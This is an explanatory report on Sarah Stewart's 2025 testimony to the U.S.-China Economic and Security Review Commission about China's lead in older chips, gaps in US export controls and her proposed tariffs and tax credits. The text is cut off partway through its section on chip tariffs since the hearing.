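# Sarah Stewart's testimony on US export controls and China's chip industry

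## What did Sarah Stewart testify about, and to whom?

On June 5, 2025, Sarah Stewart, chief executive of the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, testified about China's chip industry to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission to study relations with China and advise Congress on them. The hearing, "Dominance by Design", was about a new surge of Chinese exports and where China could cut off American supplies. Stewart spoke about foundational chips, the older kinds used in cars, medical devices and missiles. China has taken the lead in making them.

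US export controls forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. They mostly don't cover these chips, but Stewart suggested extending them to the machines that make the chips. Controls are only a small part of her 22-page statement, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), which deals mostly with Chinese subsidies, falling prices, and the tariffs and tax credits she proposed in response. She cited a survey of chip buyers by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. But she made no proposal about how BIS should review applications, catch violators or choose which foreign companies to restrict.

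### The Commission and its hearing

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 through that year's defense authorization act. According to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a group that campaigns for US factories, this was partly a concession to opponents of giving China permanent normal trade relations, which eased its way into the World Trade Organization. Countries with that status get the ordinary tariff treatment that most US trading partners enjoy.

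The charter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission provides for 12 members. Each party's leaders in the House and Senate choose three each, so Republicans and Democrats pick six apiece regardless of who holds the majority. Members serve terms of about two years and must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. They can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and obtain information directly from federal agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA. By December 1 each year, they must send Congress a report with recommendations that discusses, among many other topics, the "adequacy of United States export control laws" toward China.

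The Commission's members cannot act on what they hear, however. Their charter mentions no power to subpoena, and only Congress can turn a recommendation into law. House and Senate committees draft and amend bills and can compel witnesses to appear, and Senate committees also vote on the president's nominees. Seven weeks after Stewart's hearing, the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS, approved David Peters as the official in charge of export enforcement. The vote was 13 to 11 along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). The Commission can offer bipartisan agreement. In *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (2025), Price stressed that the members had backed that year's report unanimously, which may give their advice more weight with legislators.

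According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), Stewart was one of 50 witnesses who testified at the Commission's six hearings that year. Two commissioners, Leland Miller and Livia Shmavonian, co-chaired her hearing, which was held in a Senate office building but not run by senators. The official notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave an earlier title, "China Shock 2.0: Overcapacity and Beijing's Supply Chain Chokepoints". Economists use "China shock" for the loss of US factory jobs after Chinese exports surged in the 2000s, and "2.0" refers to a second wave, in more sophisticated goods. "Overcapacity", which means having more factories than the world's buyers can keep busy, was dropped from the title but remained central to Stewart's testimony.

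Miller (2025), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Leland Miller*, argued that a country cannot fix its trade policy once it has handed control of key supply chains to its rivals. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dominance by Design* (2025), the hearing's agenda, shows three panels. Stewart sat on the second, "Preparing for China's Counterpunch: Vectors for Supply Chain Coercion", with three other witnesses:

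- Stephen Schondelmeyer, a professor of pharmaceutical management and economics at the University of Minnesota
- Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who heads the science and technology program at MERICS, a German institute for research on China
- David Schild, executive director of the Printed Circuit Board Association of America

The panel was concerned with how China might restrict or cut off supplies that the United States needs. This helps explain why Stewart focused more on American dependence on Chinese chips than on keeping American technology from China, the usual purpose of export controls.

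### Stewart and Silverado

Stewart is a trade lawyer by training. According to her official biography, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Sarah Stewart*, she began at the Law Offices of Stewart and Stewart, where for more than five years she represented US manufacturers and workers, chiefly in the steel industry. After working for an international non-profit, she spent 2013 to 2018 at the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements, and led the talks on the environment chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. She then ran Amazon's public policy work on US trade policy and export controls before joining Silverado.

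Stewart's testimony treats China's rise in steel and aluminum as the pattern for what is now happening in chips, which reflects her years in steel. Her biography lists no post at BIS, so her experience of export controls comes from the side of the companies that must comply with them. She has dealt with BIS officials in her present job, including Matthew Axelrod, whom she interviewed at a Silverado event in February 2022, when he had just taken charge of export enforcement.

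Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, and Maureen Hinman launched Silverado Policy Accelerator in February 2021. On its About page, Silverado describes its work as bipartisan and mentions partnerships with industry, but names no funders. Its tax filing for 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, lists revenue of $3,121,842. Of that, $3,012,687, or more than 96 percent, came from contributions, and $98,675 came from services, mainly policy consulting. US law lets most charities keep their donors' names out of the public copy of these filings, so an outsider cannot tell whether chip companies, or firms that buy chips, are among the contributors. This matters because Stewart recommended tax credits for chip factories, but it is not evidence that a donor shaped her views.

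Web searches found no testimony by Stewart on export controls before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Senate Banking Committee or the House Select Committee on China. Alperovitch appeared before the House Select Committee on April 16, 2026, and urged it to maintain export controls and close their loopholes (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee also held a hearing on BIS, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, whose witnesses included former Commerce officials Nazak Nikakhtar and Kevin Wolf.

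Stewart has also testified to the executive branch, and Silverado Policy Accelerator had made its case to officials there with the power to act on it before the Commission's hearing. She spoke at a hearing of the Trade Representative's office on May 22, 2024, according to Silverado's *Silverado Submits Comments to USTR on Promoting Supply Chain Resilience* (2024). In early 2025 Silverado sent the same office comments and testimony for its investigation of China's chip policies, which can lead to tariffs. On May 7, four weeks before the Commission's hearing, it sent the Commerce Department comments on whether chip imports threaten national security.

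### Foundational and advanced chips

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The number once referred to the size of part of the transistor, the tiny switch that makes up a chip's circuits. Today it is little more than a label, but newer processes still get smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area. Stewart counted any chip made with a process of 28 nanometers or larger as foundational. Other writers call these chips "mature" or "legacy". Advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models, come from the newest processes.

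Stewart cited an estimate from a 2023 Silverado report that foundational chips, the older kind, would make up 76 percent of the 2024 capacity of foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The estimate measures capacity, not sales, and an advanced processor can sell for thousands of times the price of a simple older chip.

Stewart pointed out that engineers choose older chips for particular jobs, such as tolerating heat in military equipment, and not only when a customer cannot afford better ones. She added that nearly every product with an advanced chip also needs foundational ones. Weapons stay in service far longer than phones, so armed forces need the same older parts for many years.

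A single number only roughly marks the boundary. One of the charts in Stewart's testimony groups 22-nanometer capacity with 28-nanometer capacity. She also discussed compound semiconductors, which are chips made with materials such as silicon carbide or gallium nitride instead of ordinary silicon. Manufacturers value these chips because they handle heat and power efficiently, for example in electric vehicles, and the nanometer scale matters much less for such chips.

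### How a control works, from sale to shipment

A US company that wants to sell a Chinese factory a machine for etching circuits into silicon wafers must find out whether it needs a license. A license is BIS's permission for an export that the rules would otherwise forbid.

BIS's Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical characteristics, and whether a listed item needs a license depends largely on the destination country. In October 2022, BIS introduced new restrictions on high-end AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. In his spring 2023 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cordell Hull, who was acting head of BIS in 2019 and 2020, called these perhaps the most impactful controls yet on China's own chip industry (Hull, 2023). Because the restrictions target advanced production, a company selling an etching machine suitable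 only for older chips will probably find that the machine itself needs no license for China, which is the gap that concerned Stewart.

The company must then check the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS believes are acting, or are likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Selling to a listed buyer can require a license even for goods that would otherwise ship without one, and BIS often refuses it. When the list began in 1997, it consisted largely of front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. BIS has since added some of China's largest firms, including the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, the country's biggest foundry, in 2020. Hull counted 631 parties based in China on the list by April 2023. BIS can list a company that merely poses a risk, but in Hull's experience it almost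 always acted on past conduct.

A company still has duties after a clean result, because the rules also restrict sales for military use in China, whether or not the buyer is on a list. BIS publishes the names of some military buyers to help exporters, but warns them that the list is incomplete. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter with good reason to suspect a military purpose cannot escape liability by avoiding the facts. Hull wanted the government to hold companies to this standard, particularly on sales to China, where the line between civilian and military organizations is often unclear.

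If any of these checks shows that the sale needs a license, the company applies to BIS and explains what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. For some buyers, officials start from a presumption of denial, meaning that they expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. They judge other applications case by case. In *Statement of Alan F. Estevez*, written while he was head of BIS, Estevez (2022) described its mission as serving national security, foreign policy and economic objectives together, and promoting American technological leadership. These aims compete, because refusing a sale may keep a useful machine from a rival's army but also costs an American manufacturer revenue.

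BIS can sometimes restrict goods made in other countries. After BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, Huawei's suppliers could get around the restriction by moving production offshore. BIS responded in 2020 by extending its foreign direct product rule to make it hard for Huawei to buy chips from any factory in the world that used American design software or chipmaking equipment. It has since applied versions of the rule to Russia and to Chinese supercomputing. Hull thought the rule greatly changed the reach of US law. He also warned that controls become less effective as technology advances and buyers find other sources, and that they work best when allies impose them too.

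The etching machine in the example could therefore need a license because of what it can do, who is buying it or how it will be used. If it makes only older chips, and the factory isn't on any list and has no apparent military customers, the company can usually ship it without a license. Such sales helped China build the foundational chip industry that Stewart described to the Commission.

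## Why did she say that China's lead in older chips weakens export controls?

In her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Stewart pointed to a gap in US and allied controls on older, "foundational" chips, which nearly all products with advanced chips also need. She argued that Chinese state support lets factories grow beyond world demand and push competitors out. Once American manufacturers rely on Chinese chips, Beijing can threaten to withhold them whenever Washington tightens controls on advanced ones. That threat could deter the United States from restricting AI chips even if it keeps its lead in them.

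The gap is real, and in 2025 China did use its hold on mineral supplies to get a chip-related control lifted. But China has a much larger share of the market for minerals than for older chips, and there is less evidence that the United States already depends on Chinese chips.

### Where the equipment rules stop

BIS concentrates on chips it calls advanced-node. A logic chip, which does a device's calculations, counts as advanced if it is made with a process of 16 nanometers or smaller, or if its transistors stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. Flash memory, used for storage, counts if it has 128 or more layers of cells. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, BIS has used cell size and density since December 2024. An ordinary 28-nanometer logic chip is well outside these limits.

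The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* limits what companies can sell to a Chinese plant based on what the plant makes. If the plant produces advanced-node chips, the seller needs a license for any item under US jurisdiction that it knows will go into chip production there. If the seller doesn't know what kind of chips the plant makes, it still needs a license for chipmaking machines, materials, software and know-how. These requirements don't apply to a plant that the seller knows makes only older chips. The regulation also restricts parts and tools that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking equipment.

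Other rules restrict particular machines regardless of their destination within China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and some that use deep ultraviolet light. In October 2023 BIS added equipment for certain chips below 16 nanometers, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. In December 2024 it added some "node-agnostic" tools, which can make both old and new chips. The market research firm TrendForce (2024) expected the December package to hamper the growth of older-chip capacity as well.

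Stewart therefore exaggerated when she wrote that China could import as much equipment as it wanted for foundational chips, but she was right about the controls' general aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it had designed the controls to hit advanced production without significantly disturbing commercial supply chains. Stewart compared this policy to stopping China from making carbon fiber while letting it corner the world market for aluminum.

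### China's share of the world's capacity

Older chips made up 88 percent of worldwide chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40 percent by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026, updated in August). China's share of older-chip production is harder to establish.

Stewart used a projection by SEMI, an industry association, that China would be able to process 10.1 million wafers a month at the end of 2025. Wafers are the thin silicon discs that factories cut into chips. The regions in her chart total 33.7 million wafers a month, so China's share is 30 percent. That figure covers all chips, not just foundational ones. It also appears to count factories by location, in which case it includes plants in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC.

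Stewart put China's share of foundational chips alone at more than 30 percent in 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, put China's capacity that year at 3.0 million of the world's 8.5 million wafers a month, or 35 percent, up from 1.2 million of 6 million, or 20 percent, in 2015. China thus added 1.8 million of the 2.5 million wafers of new monthly capacity worldwide, or nearly three-quarters.

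More recent estimates show slower growth in China's share. In its August 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service cited a TrendForce estimate that China produced 34 percent of mature chips in 2024, and a forecast that its share would exceed 38 percent by 2030, possibly sooner. The Service also put mature processes at about 60 percent of world capacity. Stewart's figure was 70 percent for the whole industry, and her 76 percent covered only foundries.

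### State money and the example of steel

Much of the growth in China's capacity depends on public money. Stewart said the first two rounds of the "Big Fund", China's national investment fund for chips, had bought more than $50 billion in shares, and another $47 billion was planned for the third. Provincial funds had put in about $45 billion. Companies also received cheap land and tax breaks, and government bodies owned more than 80 percent of the memory maker CXMT and more than 90 percent of YMTC, another memory maker. In 2024 China imported a record $49.2 billion of chipmaking equipment, more than twice as much as Taiwan, the second-largest importer.

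Stewart expected chips to follow the path of steel and aluminum. China has close to half the world's crude steel capacity and more than half of its primary aluminum capacity. When demand falls, private producers that lose money on every ton have to cut output, while state-backed producers can keep going or even expand, and they end the slump with a larger market share. China's gains were especially large after the 2008 financial crisis. Stewart saw the same pattern later in batteries and solar modules.

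The comparison with steel fits the chip industry's financing better than its product. Buyers can get steel of a given grade from many mills, but a chip designed for one foundry's process may need redesign and testing before another foundry can make it. That slows Chinese firms as they try to win customers, but it also makes the customers they do win harder for rivals to win back.

Stewart's main evidence of a coming glut is a projection that the supply of 22- and 28-nanometer chips will exceed demand by 230 percent in 2027. Taken literally, this means supply will be more than three times demand. But her chart's title refers to the increase in capacity and demand, so the figure may compare only the growth in each, which would imply a much smaller surplus. She acknowledged that more extensive data were hard to get. Several think tanks studied the question in spring 2024 and reached no consensus,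 according to a review on Publicnow. Construction has continued since then. Jason Oxman, who heads a technology trade association, told CIO Dive that chip companies plan to invest about $1 trillion in new plants through 2030, much of it from China.

### Falling prices, and who gains from them

Stewart's clearest example of harm is Wolfspeed, a US maker of silicon carbide wafers. An industry representative she cited said that Wolfspeed had charged $1,500 for a 6-inch wafer two years earlier, while Chinese suppliers now charged as little as $500. Wolfspeed's market share fell from 53 percent in 2022 to 34 percent in 2024, and two Chinese firms reached 17 percent each. According to one press report she cited, weak demand as well as Chinese pricing caused the company's troubles, so subsidies were probably not the only cause.

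The other prices Stewart cites come mostly from trade journalism and Silverado's own research. Silverado found that some Chinese chips cost 20 to more than 30 percent less than competitors' in 2022 and 2023. Stewart called the evidence for low Chinese prices "anecdotal" because no comprehensive price data are public. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 update contains no newer prices. The trend has reversed for NAND flash, a type of storage chip. By October 2025, TrendForce was advertising a report on a surge in NAND flash prices, which it attributed to AI and a shortage of hard drives.

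The most systematic price comparison is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, published in December 2024. The bureau asked 22 chip suppliers about the Chinese foundries they used. Where a comparison was possible, the Chinese foundry was cheaper for 72 percent of wafers, and the median price was 10 percent lower. The advantage is real but far smaller than in Stewart's most striking examples.

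Cheap chips help the companies that buy them, at least at first. Some suppliers told BIS that Chinese expansion could reduce their production costs, and one expected more competitive products as a result. Others feared that subsidized rivals would undercut them. Some already could not find a foundry outside China willing to take their orders, partly because the work did not pay well enough. If more foundries give up this business, buyers could later face higher prices and fewer alternatives.

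### Does the United States depend on Chinese chips?

BIS also surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products, from carmakers to defense contractors. Their combined revenue was almost $3 trillion. Products that made up two-thirds of their sales contained, or probably contained, at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. Stewart quoted BIS's conclusion that use of these chips was "pervasive", but left out its statement in the next paragraph that it was "also shallow". Chinese foundries made only about 2.8 percent of the chips in these products, or 1.3 percent by value.

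The estimate is uncertain because some 44 percent of the companies could not tell whether they used Chinese-made chips, and three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the estimated use. However, companies that knew their supply chains well reported similarly low shares. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) concluded from the survey that the danger was subsidized prices driving out competitors, rather than dependence.

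According to Stewart, China supplied 34 percent of US semiconductor imports by number in 2024, but only 5 percent by value. Most were simple parts such as diodes and transistors. Neither figure includes Chinese chips inside imported phones, appliances or cars.

A low average does not rule out dependence, because a single missing part can stop an assembly line, and the average car in BIS's survey contained more than 1,700 chips. The risk depends on how many Chinese chips have no substitute. Suppliers said that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips they had made in Chinese foundries, but Chinese foundries accounted for less than 2 percent of the suppliers' total chip sales. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate that well under 1 percent of their chips could come only from China. The survey supports Stewart's concern about where the market is heading more than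 a claim that the United States is already dependent.

### China's mineral restrictions

Stewart's best evidence that China would use such dependence was its restrictions on mineral exports. In December 2024, in response to new US controls on chips and equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use some of these minerals. In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets.

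This pressure worked a month after she testified. In July 2025, BIS withdrew its license requirement for sales of chip-design software to China after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS also reportedly held back other export control actions during tariff talks with China.

China announced much broader rare earth controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later, it extended a separate suspension of restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States until January 27, 2027, as reported in Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral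 export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licensing system from April 2025 remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These short extensions let Beijing renew the threat every few months.

Washington has been cautious during the truce. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found that China's chip policies harmed American industry but set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027, which avoided disrupting the truce, according to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip*. The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip (Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026)). That decision is harder to attribute to Chinese pressure because the administration also wanted revenue. In August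 2025 it had approved sales of a weaker Nvidia chip in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths but makes only about a third of the world's older chips. Its success with magnets shows that it will use a strong position against US controls, but not that its position in older chips is strong enough for this to work.

### The Nexperia dispute

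The dispute over Nexperia is a closer test of her claim. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by China's Wingtech, that makes simple chips for cars and other products. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, and so to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, fearing that Wingtech would move the company's technology and production to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites.

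About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers on several continents warned of production stoppages. Fears of a shortage eased in early November, when Nexperia prepared to restart shipments from China as part of the trade truce (Chaiyaporn, *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce*, 2025). The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year.

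This supports Stewart's claim that cheap, older chips can give China leverage over US export controls. However, rare earths were part of the same negotiations, so nobody can say how much the chips contributed. The bottleneck was also in packaging and testing, which the Dongguan plant does, while Nexperia made many of the wafers in Europe. Stewart stressed wafer capacity, although she also reported that China has 30 percent of the world's capacity for assembly, testing and packaging.

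The dispute also shows how leverage can fade. After Nexperia's Dutch side cut off wafers to the Chinese operation, the Chinese operation moved to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to its top executive (Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). That report appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in showing a recovery. The Dutch company kept its 2025 revenue steady at $2.04 billion but booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq (2026), *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*). In November 2026 the two sides were still in dispute, and Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over what it called a rival supply chain (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court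 over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

### The case against wider equipment controls

Stewart recognized that the main difficulty with closing the gap in the rules by restricting machines for older chips too is that other countries also make them. US companies earned 47 percent of the world's revenue from chipmaking equipment in 2022, Japanese companies 26 percent and EU companies 18 percent. If the US acted alone, Japanese and Dutch firms could take over the sales that US companies lost.

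Allies have not fully matched US controls even on China's advanced plants, as McGuire (2025) told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, favored countrywide restrictions on any equipment capable of advanced production, partly to stop China from dominating older chips. Allies may resist such restrictions. Fortune (2024) noted that they still sell to China's chip industry and might consider curbs on older chips excessive. A bill now before Congress would press allies to match US rules.

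Another objection is that controls encourage China to develop its own machines. Revenue at 19 Chinese equipment makers that Silverado tracks rose from $3.2 billion in 2021 to $9.1 billion in 2024, while the US tightened controls and China spent heavily on subsidies. The effects of the two are hard to separate, and by 2014, years before the main US restrictions, China had already set out to build a complete chip industry. McGuire considers chipmaking equipment uniquely hard for China to replace, but that is probably less true of machines for older chips, which are simpler to copy.

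Stewart argued that delay would still be worthwhile. Chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, so restrictions on parts and servicing could slow factories that China has already equipped. Another argument for wider controls is that experience with older chips can help a company make advanced ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts believe that one generation of chips shares up to 80 percent of its technology with the next.

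But wider controls would invite the retaliation that Stewart warned about. The forecasts point to a gradual rise in China's leverage, not a sharp one soon, which weakens the case for acting now. That leaves some time to find other suppliers of chips and minerals before China has a reason to cut off its own supplies.

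## What did she recommend, and what came of it?

Stewart recommended nine measures, mostly tax credits and tariffs, and only two were export controls. Her most distinctive idea was a "component tariff", a charge on foreign chips inside imported products such as cars and phones. The government announced two chip tariffs within eight months of the hearing, but neither followed that design. Officials were still drafting a broader tariff in September 2026. The Commission's 2025 report quoted her once, on what older chips are used for, and adopted none of her tariff proposals.

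Stewart (2025) grouped the measures under three aims, which she called build, protect and promote. She argued that they would work better together, because Chinese pricing can ruin a new factory even if taxpayers helped build it.

| Proposal | Kind of measure | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Extend and widen the tax credit for chip factories | Subsidy | Congress |
| Add tax incentives for minerals and other inputs | Subsidy | Congress |
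| Revive a safeguard against surges of Chinese imports | Tariff, with limits on public contracts and investment | Congress |
| Restrict machines and parts for making older chips | Export control | BIS |
| Create a temporary power to block exports that help China dominate a supply chain | Export control | Congress |
| Make subsidized equipment makers put US and allied customers first | Condition on subsidies | Congress |
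| Tax foreign chips inside imported products | Tariff | The president, Commerce or the Trade Representative |
| Make importers trace the chips in their products | Disclosure rule | Congress |
| Lower the tariff on products that contain US chips | Tariff | The executive branch, or Congress |

### Tax credits for chip factories

Building a chip plant costs 37 to 50 percent more in the United States than in China and other major chip-producing countries, according to industry figures Stewart cited, although the machines cost about the same. The advanced manufacturing investment credit, part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, narrows that gap by refunding part of what a company spends on a plant. Stewart asked Congress to extend the credit for at least ten years. She also wanted it to cover chip-grade polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers, and compound materials such as silicon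 carbide.

Stewart asked Congress to extend the credit. A month after the hearing, Congress instead raised it from 25 to 35 percent and kept the requirement that companies start construction by the end of 2026.

Stewart conceded that the credit would reduce government revenue, but she did not estimate by how much. She argued that the money would go further if Congress also acted against low Chinese prices and helped US factories find customers. That is plausible for older chips, since a credit for construction does little for a plant that later loses money on every order.

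### A safeguard against import surges

In 2000, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, Congress passed a temporary safeguard known as Section 421. It let the United States restrict a Chinese product if imports were rising fast enough to disrupt the market and injure or threaten American producers. The government did not have to prove the prices were unfair. It used the safeguard in several cases before the law expired in 2013.

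Stewart wanted Congress to bring it back with an earlier trigger. The Commerce Department or the International Trade Commission, which judges whether imports have injured US industries, would monitor Chinese production and factory capacity as well as trade. Producers would need less evidence to show that a surge threatened them. The tariffs would also apply to goods from third countries where Chinese firms had invested heavily to export to the United States.

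An earlier trigger would mean acting on forecasts, which are uncertain for older chips. If the expected glut never came, American buyers would have paid higher prices for no benefit. A new safeguard also poses a legal problem, because China accepted the original as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization but has not agreed to another. It could challenge the new safeguard or retaliate. Stewart answered that China had benefited from the original's expiry without carrying out the market reforms it had promised, which is a better argument that a new safeguard would be fair than that it would be legal.

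### Export controls and conditions on subsidies

BIS could use its existing powers to restrict machines that make older chips and the parts that keep those machines running. Because Japanese and Dutch companies sell competing machines, Stewart suggested offering Japan and the Netherlands lower US tariffs if they adopted similar restrictions. If they refused, the United States could consider using its foreign direct product rule to block those companies' sales to China.

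BIS could tighten its rules without a new law. According to *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter of the Commission's annual report, SMIC's Entity List restrictions exempted its production of older chips. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was not on the list.

Stewart's other proposed export control would need legislation from Congress. It would let the Commerce Department temporarily block exports of US equipment or technology that China was importing to dominate a supply chain, if China was likely to use that dominance against the United States. The power would cover every industry in Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for leadership in advanced manufacturing. It would apply even to widely available technology, which BIS might otherwise leave uncontrolled because buyers can get it elsewhere. Stewart accepted that this would require allies' cooperation. But threatening to block their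 companies' sales could make them less willing to cooperate.

She also proposed requiring equipment makers that receive federal funding or tax credits to put US and allied customers ahead of Chinese ones. She had pressed for conditions on chip subsidies in 2022, when Congress was considering $52 billion for the chip industry, in an essay for the website Lawfare with Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS. The House and Senate bills already barred foreign adversaries from receiving the money, but the essay called for "stronger policy direction", according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *How Congress Can Ensure CHIPS Act Funding Advances National Security Interests*.

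The law that Congress passed that summer bars companies that take its grants from materially expanding chip production in China for ten years. If they break the agreement, the Commerce Department can recover the money. It is unclear whether the essay affected these terms. The law makes exceptions for older chips, including new capacity that mainly serves the Chinese market, so companies that took grants could still expand in much of the industry that Stewart later warned the Commission about.

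### Taxing the chip inside the product

Stewart estimates that the United States imports less than $2 billion of chips directly from China each year. Other Chinese chips arrive inside finished goods, and a tariff on chips alone does not cover them. Her component tariff would apply only to the value of the foreign chips in a product.

The rate would depend on where the chip was fabricated, but trade statistics usually record where it was finished. As the Commission pointed out, a chip fabricated in China and packaged in Malaysia therefore doesn't count as Chinese.

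Stewart combined this charge with a reward for using American chips. Customs officers would multiply the value of the US chips in a product by a set number and subtract the result from the product's taxable value. In her example, a $100 product contains $10 of US chips and the multiplier is four. Customs subtracts $40 and applies a 10 percent tariff to the remaining $60, so the importer pays $6 instead of $10.

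The table applies both ideas to a $100 internet router assembled outside China with $10 of chips. Stewart didn't propose a rate for the component tariff, so the table uses the 50 percent that the United States already charges on chips imported directly from China.

| Tariff | Router with Chinese chips | Router with US chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on separately imported Chinese chips only | $0 | $0 |
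| 50% on the Chinese chips inside the router | $5 | $0 |
| 10% on the router, with the bonus for US chips | $10 | $6 |
| The last two combined | $15 | $6 |

Together the two measures favor US chips by $9, nearly the full price of the chips. That is far more than the 10 percent median discount that BIS found at Chinese foundries, so a smaller multiplier might be enough for many products. The bonus also depends on the product facing a tariff, so an importer of duty-free goods would gain nothing from it.

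Importers would have to know where every chip came from, and many of the companies that BIS surveyed did not. Stewart recommended a "Know Your Chip" law, which would gradually require importers to find out where the chips in their products were designed and made, with the requirements based on risk. She compared it to a federal program that traces imports of more than 1,100 species of seafood, though tracing every chip in a car is much harder than tracing a fish.

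Some companies will have to do this work anyway, because from 2027 US law bars federal agencies from buying products with chips from SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Commission warned that compliance could be hard because defense suppliers know little about where their chips come from.

Tariffs also raise costs for American manufacturers and consumers. In the opinion column *Broad Tariffs on Semiconductors Risk Economic Harm and American Security*, Mihalick (2026) urged the government to keep chip tariffs targeted for this reason. Taxing only the chips in a product partly addresses that concern.

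But Stewart also suggested extending the tariff to chips from any country whose supplies China could disrupt. Otherwise, she argued, buyers would switch from Chinese chips to chips from other Asian countries, especially if China retaliated with tariffs on American chips. Extending the tariff would make it much more expensive. It could also then apply to Japan, and she did not explain how to reconcile that with seeking Japan's help on equipment controls.

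### How the Commission responded

The Commission largely shared Stewart's view of the danger. *Chained to China* called older chips a likely future vulnerability and said that terms such as "legacy" played down their importance. It quoted her oral testimony: "These are chips that, in many cases, are quite innovative". Silverado Policy Accelerator's *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2025 Report* (2025) thanked the Commission for the reference and mentioned component tariffs and Know Your Chip as ideas from her testimony, but the Commission's passage quoting her discusses neither.

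The chapter described the present more cautiously than Stewart did, finding that direct US exposure to Chinese chips was still limited and that Chinese factories did not yet show signs of overcapacity. It still predicted a glut, based partly on a forecast that China's share of older-chip capacity would reach 47 percent by 2027. The forecast that the Congressional Research Service cited in 2026 showed a much slower rise.

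The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes no proposal to create a component tariff, revive the safeguard or make importers trace their chips. Its recommendations on export controls mostly concern advanced chips and enforcement, not machines for making older chips. The Trade Representative and the Commerce Department were still investigating chip imports when the Commission finished its report, which may be why it did not address chip tariffs.

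The Commission's recommendations came closest to hers on subsidies. It asked Congress to extend the factory tax credit to other strategic industries, while she had wanted it to last longer and cover more chip materials. It also proposed that government purchasing plans require two sources for important parts, including older chips. This would create demand for suppliers outside China without a tariff, but only for products the government buys.

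American chipmakers export more than half of what they make at home, according to Stewart, so they can lose sales to Chinese rivals in other countries, where US tariffs don't apply. To address this, the Commission also recommended that the United States and its partners recognize each other's findings of unfair trade. If US officials found that Chinese firms were selling below a fair price, for example, they could ask a partner to act in its own market. Stewart had called for coordination with allies, but the Commission did not credit her with this idea.

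### Chip tariffs since the hearing

Two laws give the executive branch ways to tax chip imports. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Trade Representative respond to unfair foreign practices. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department investigates.

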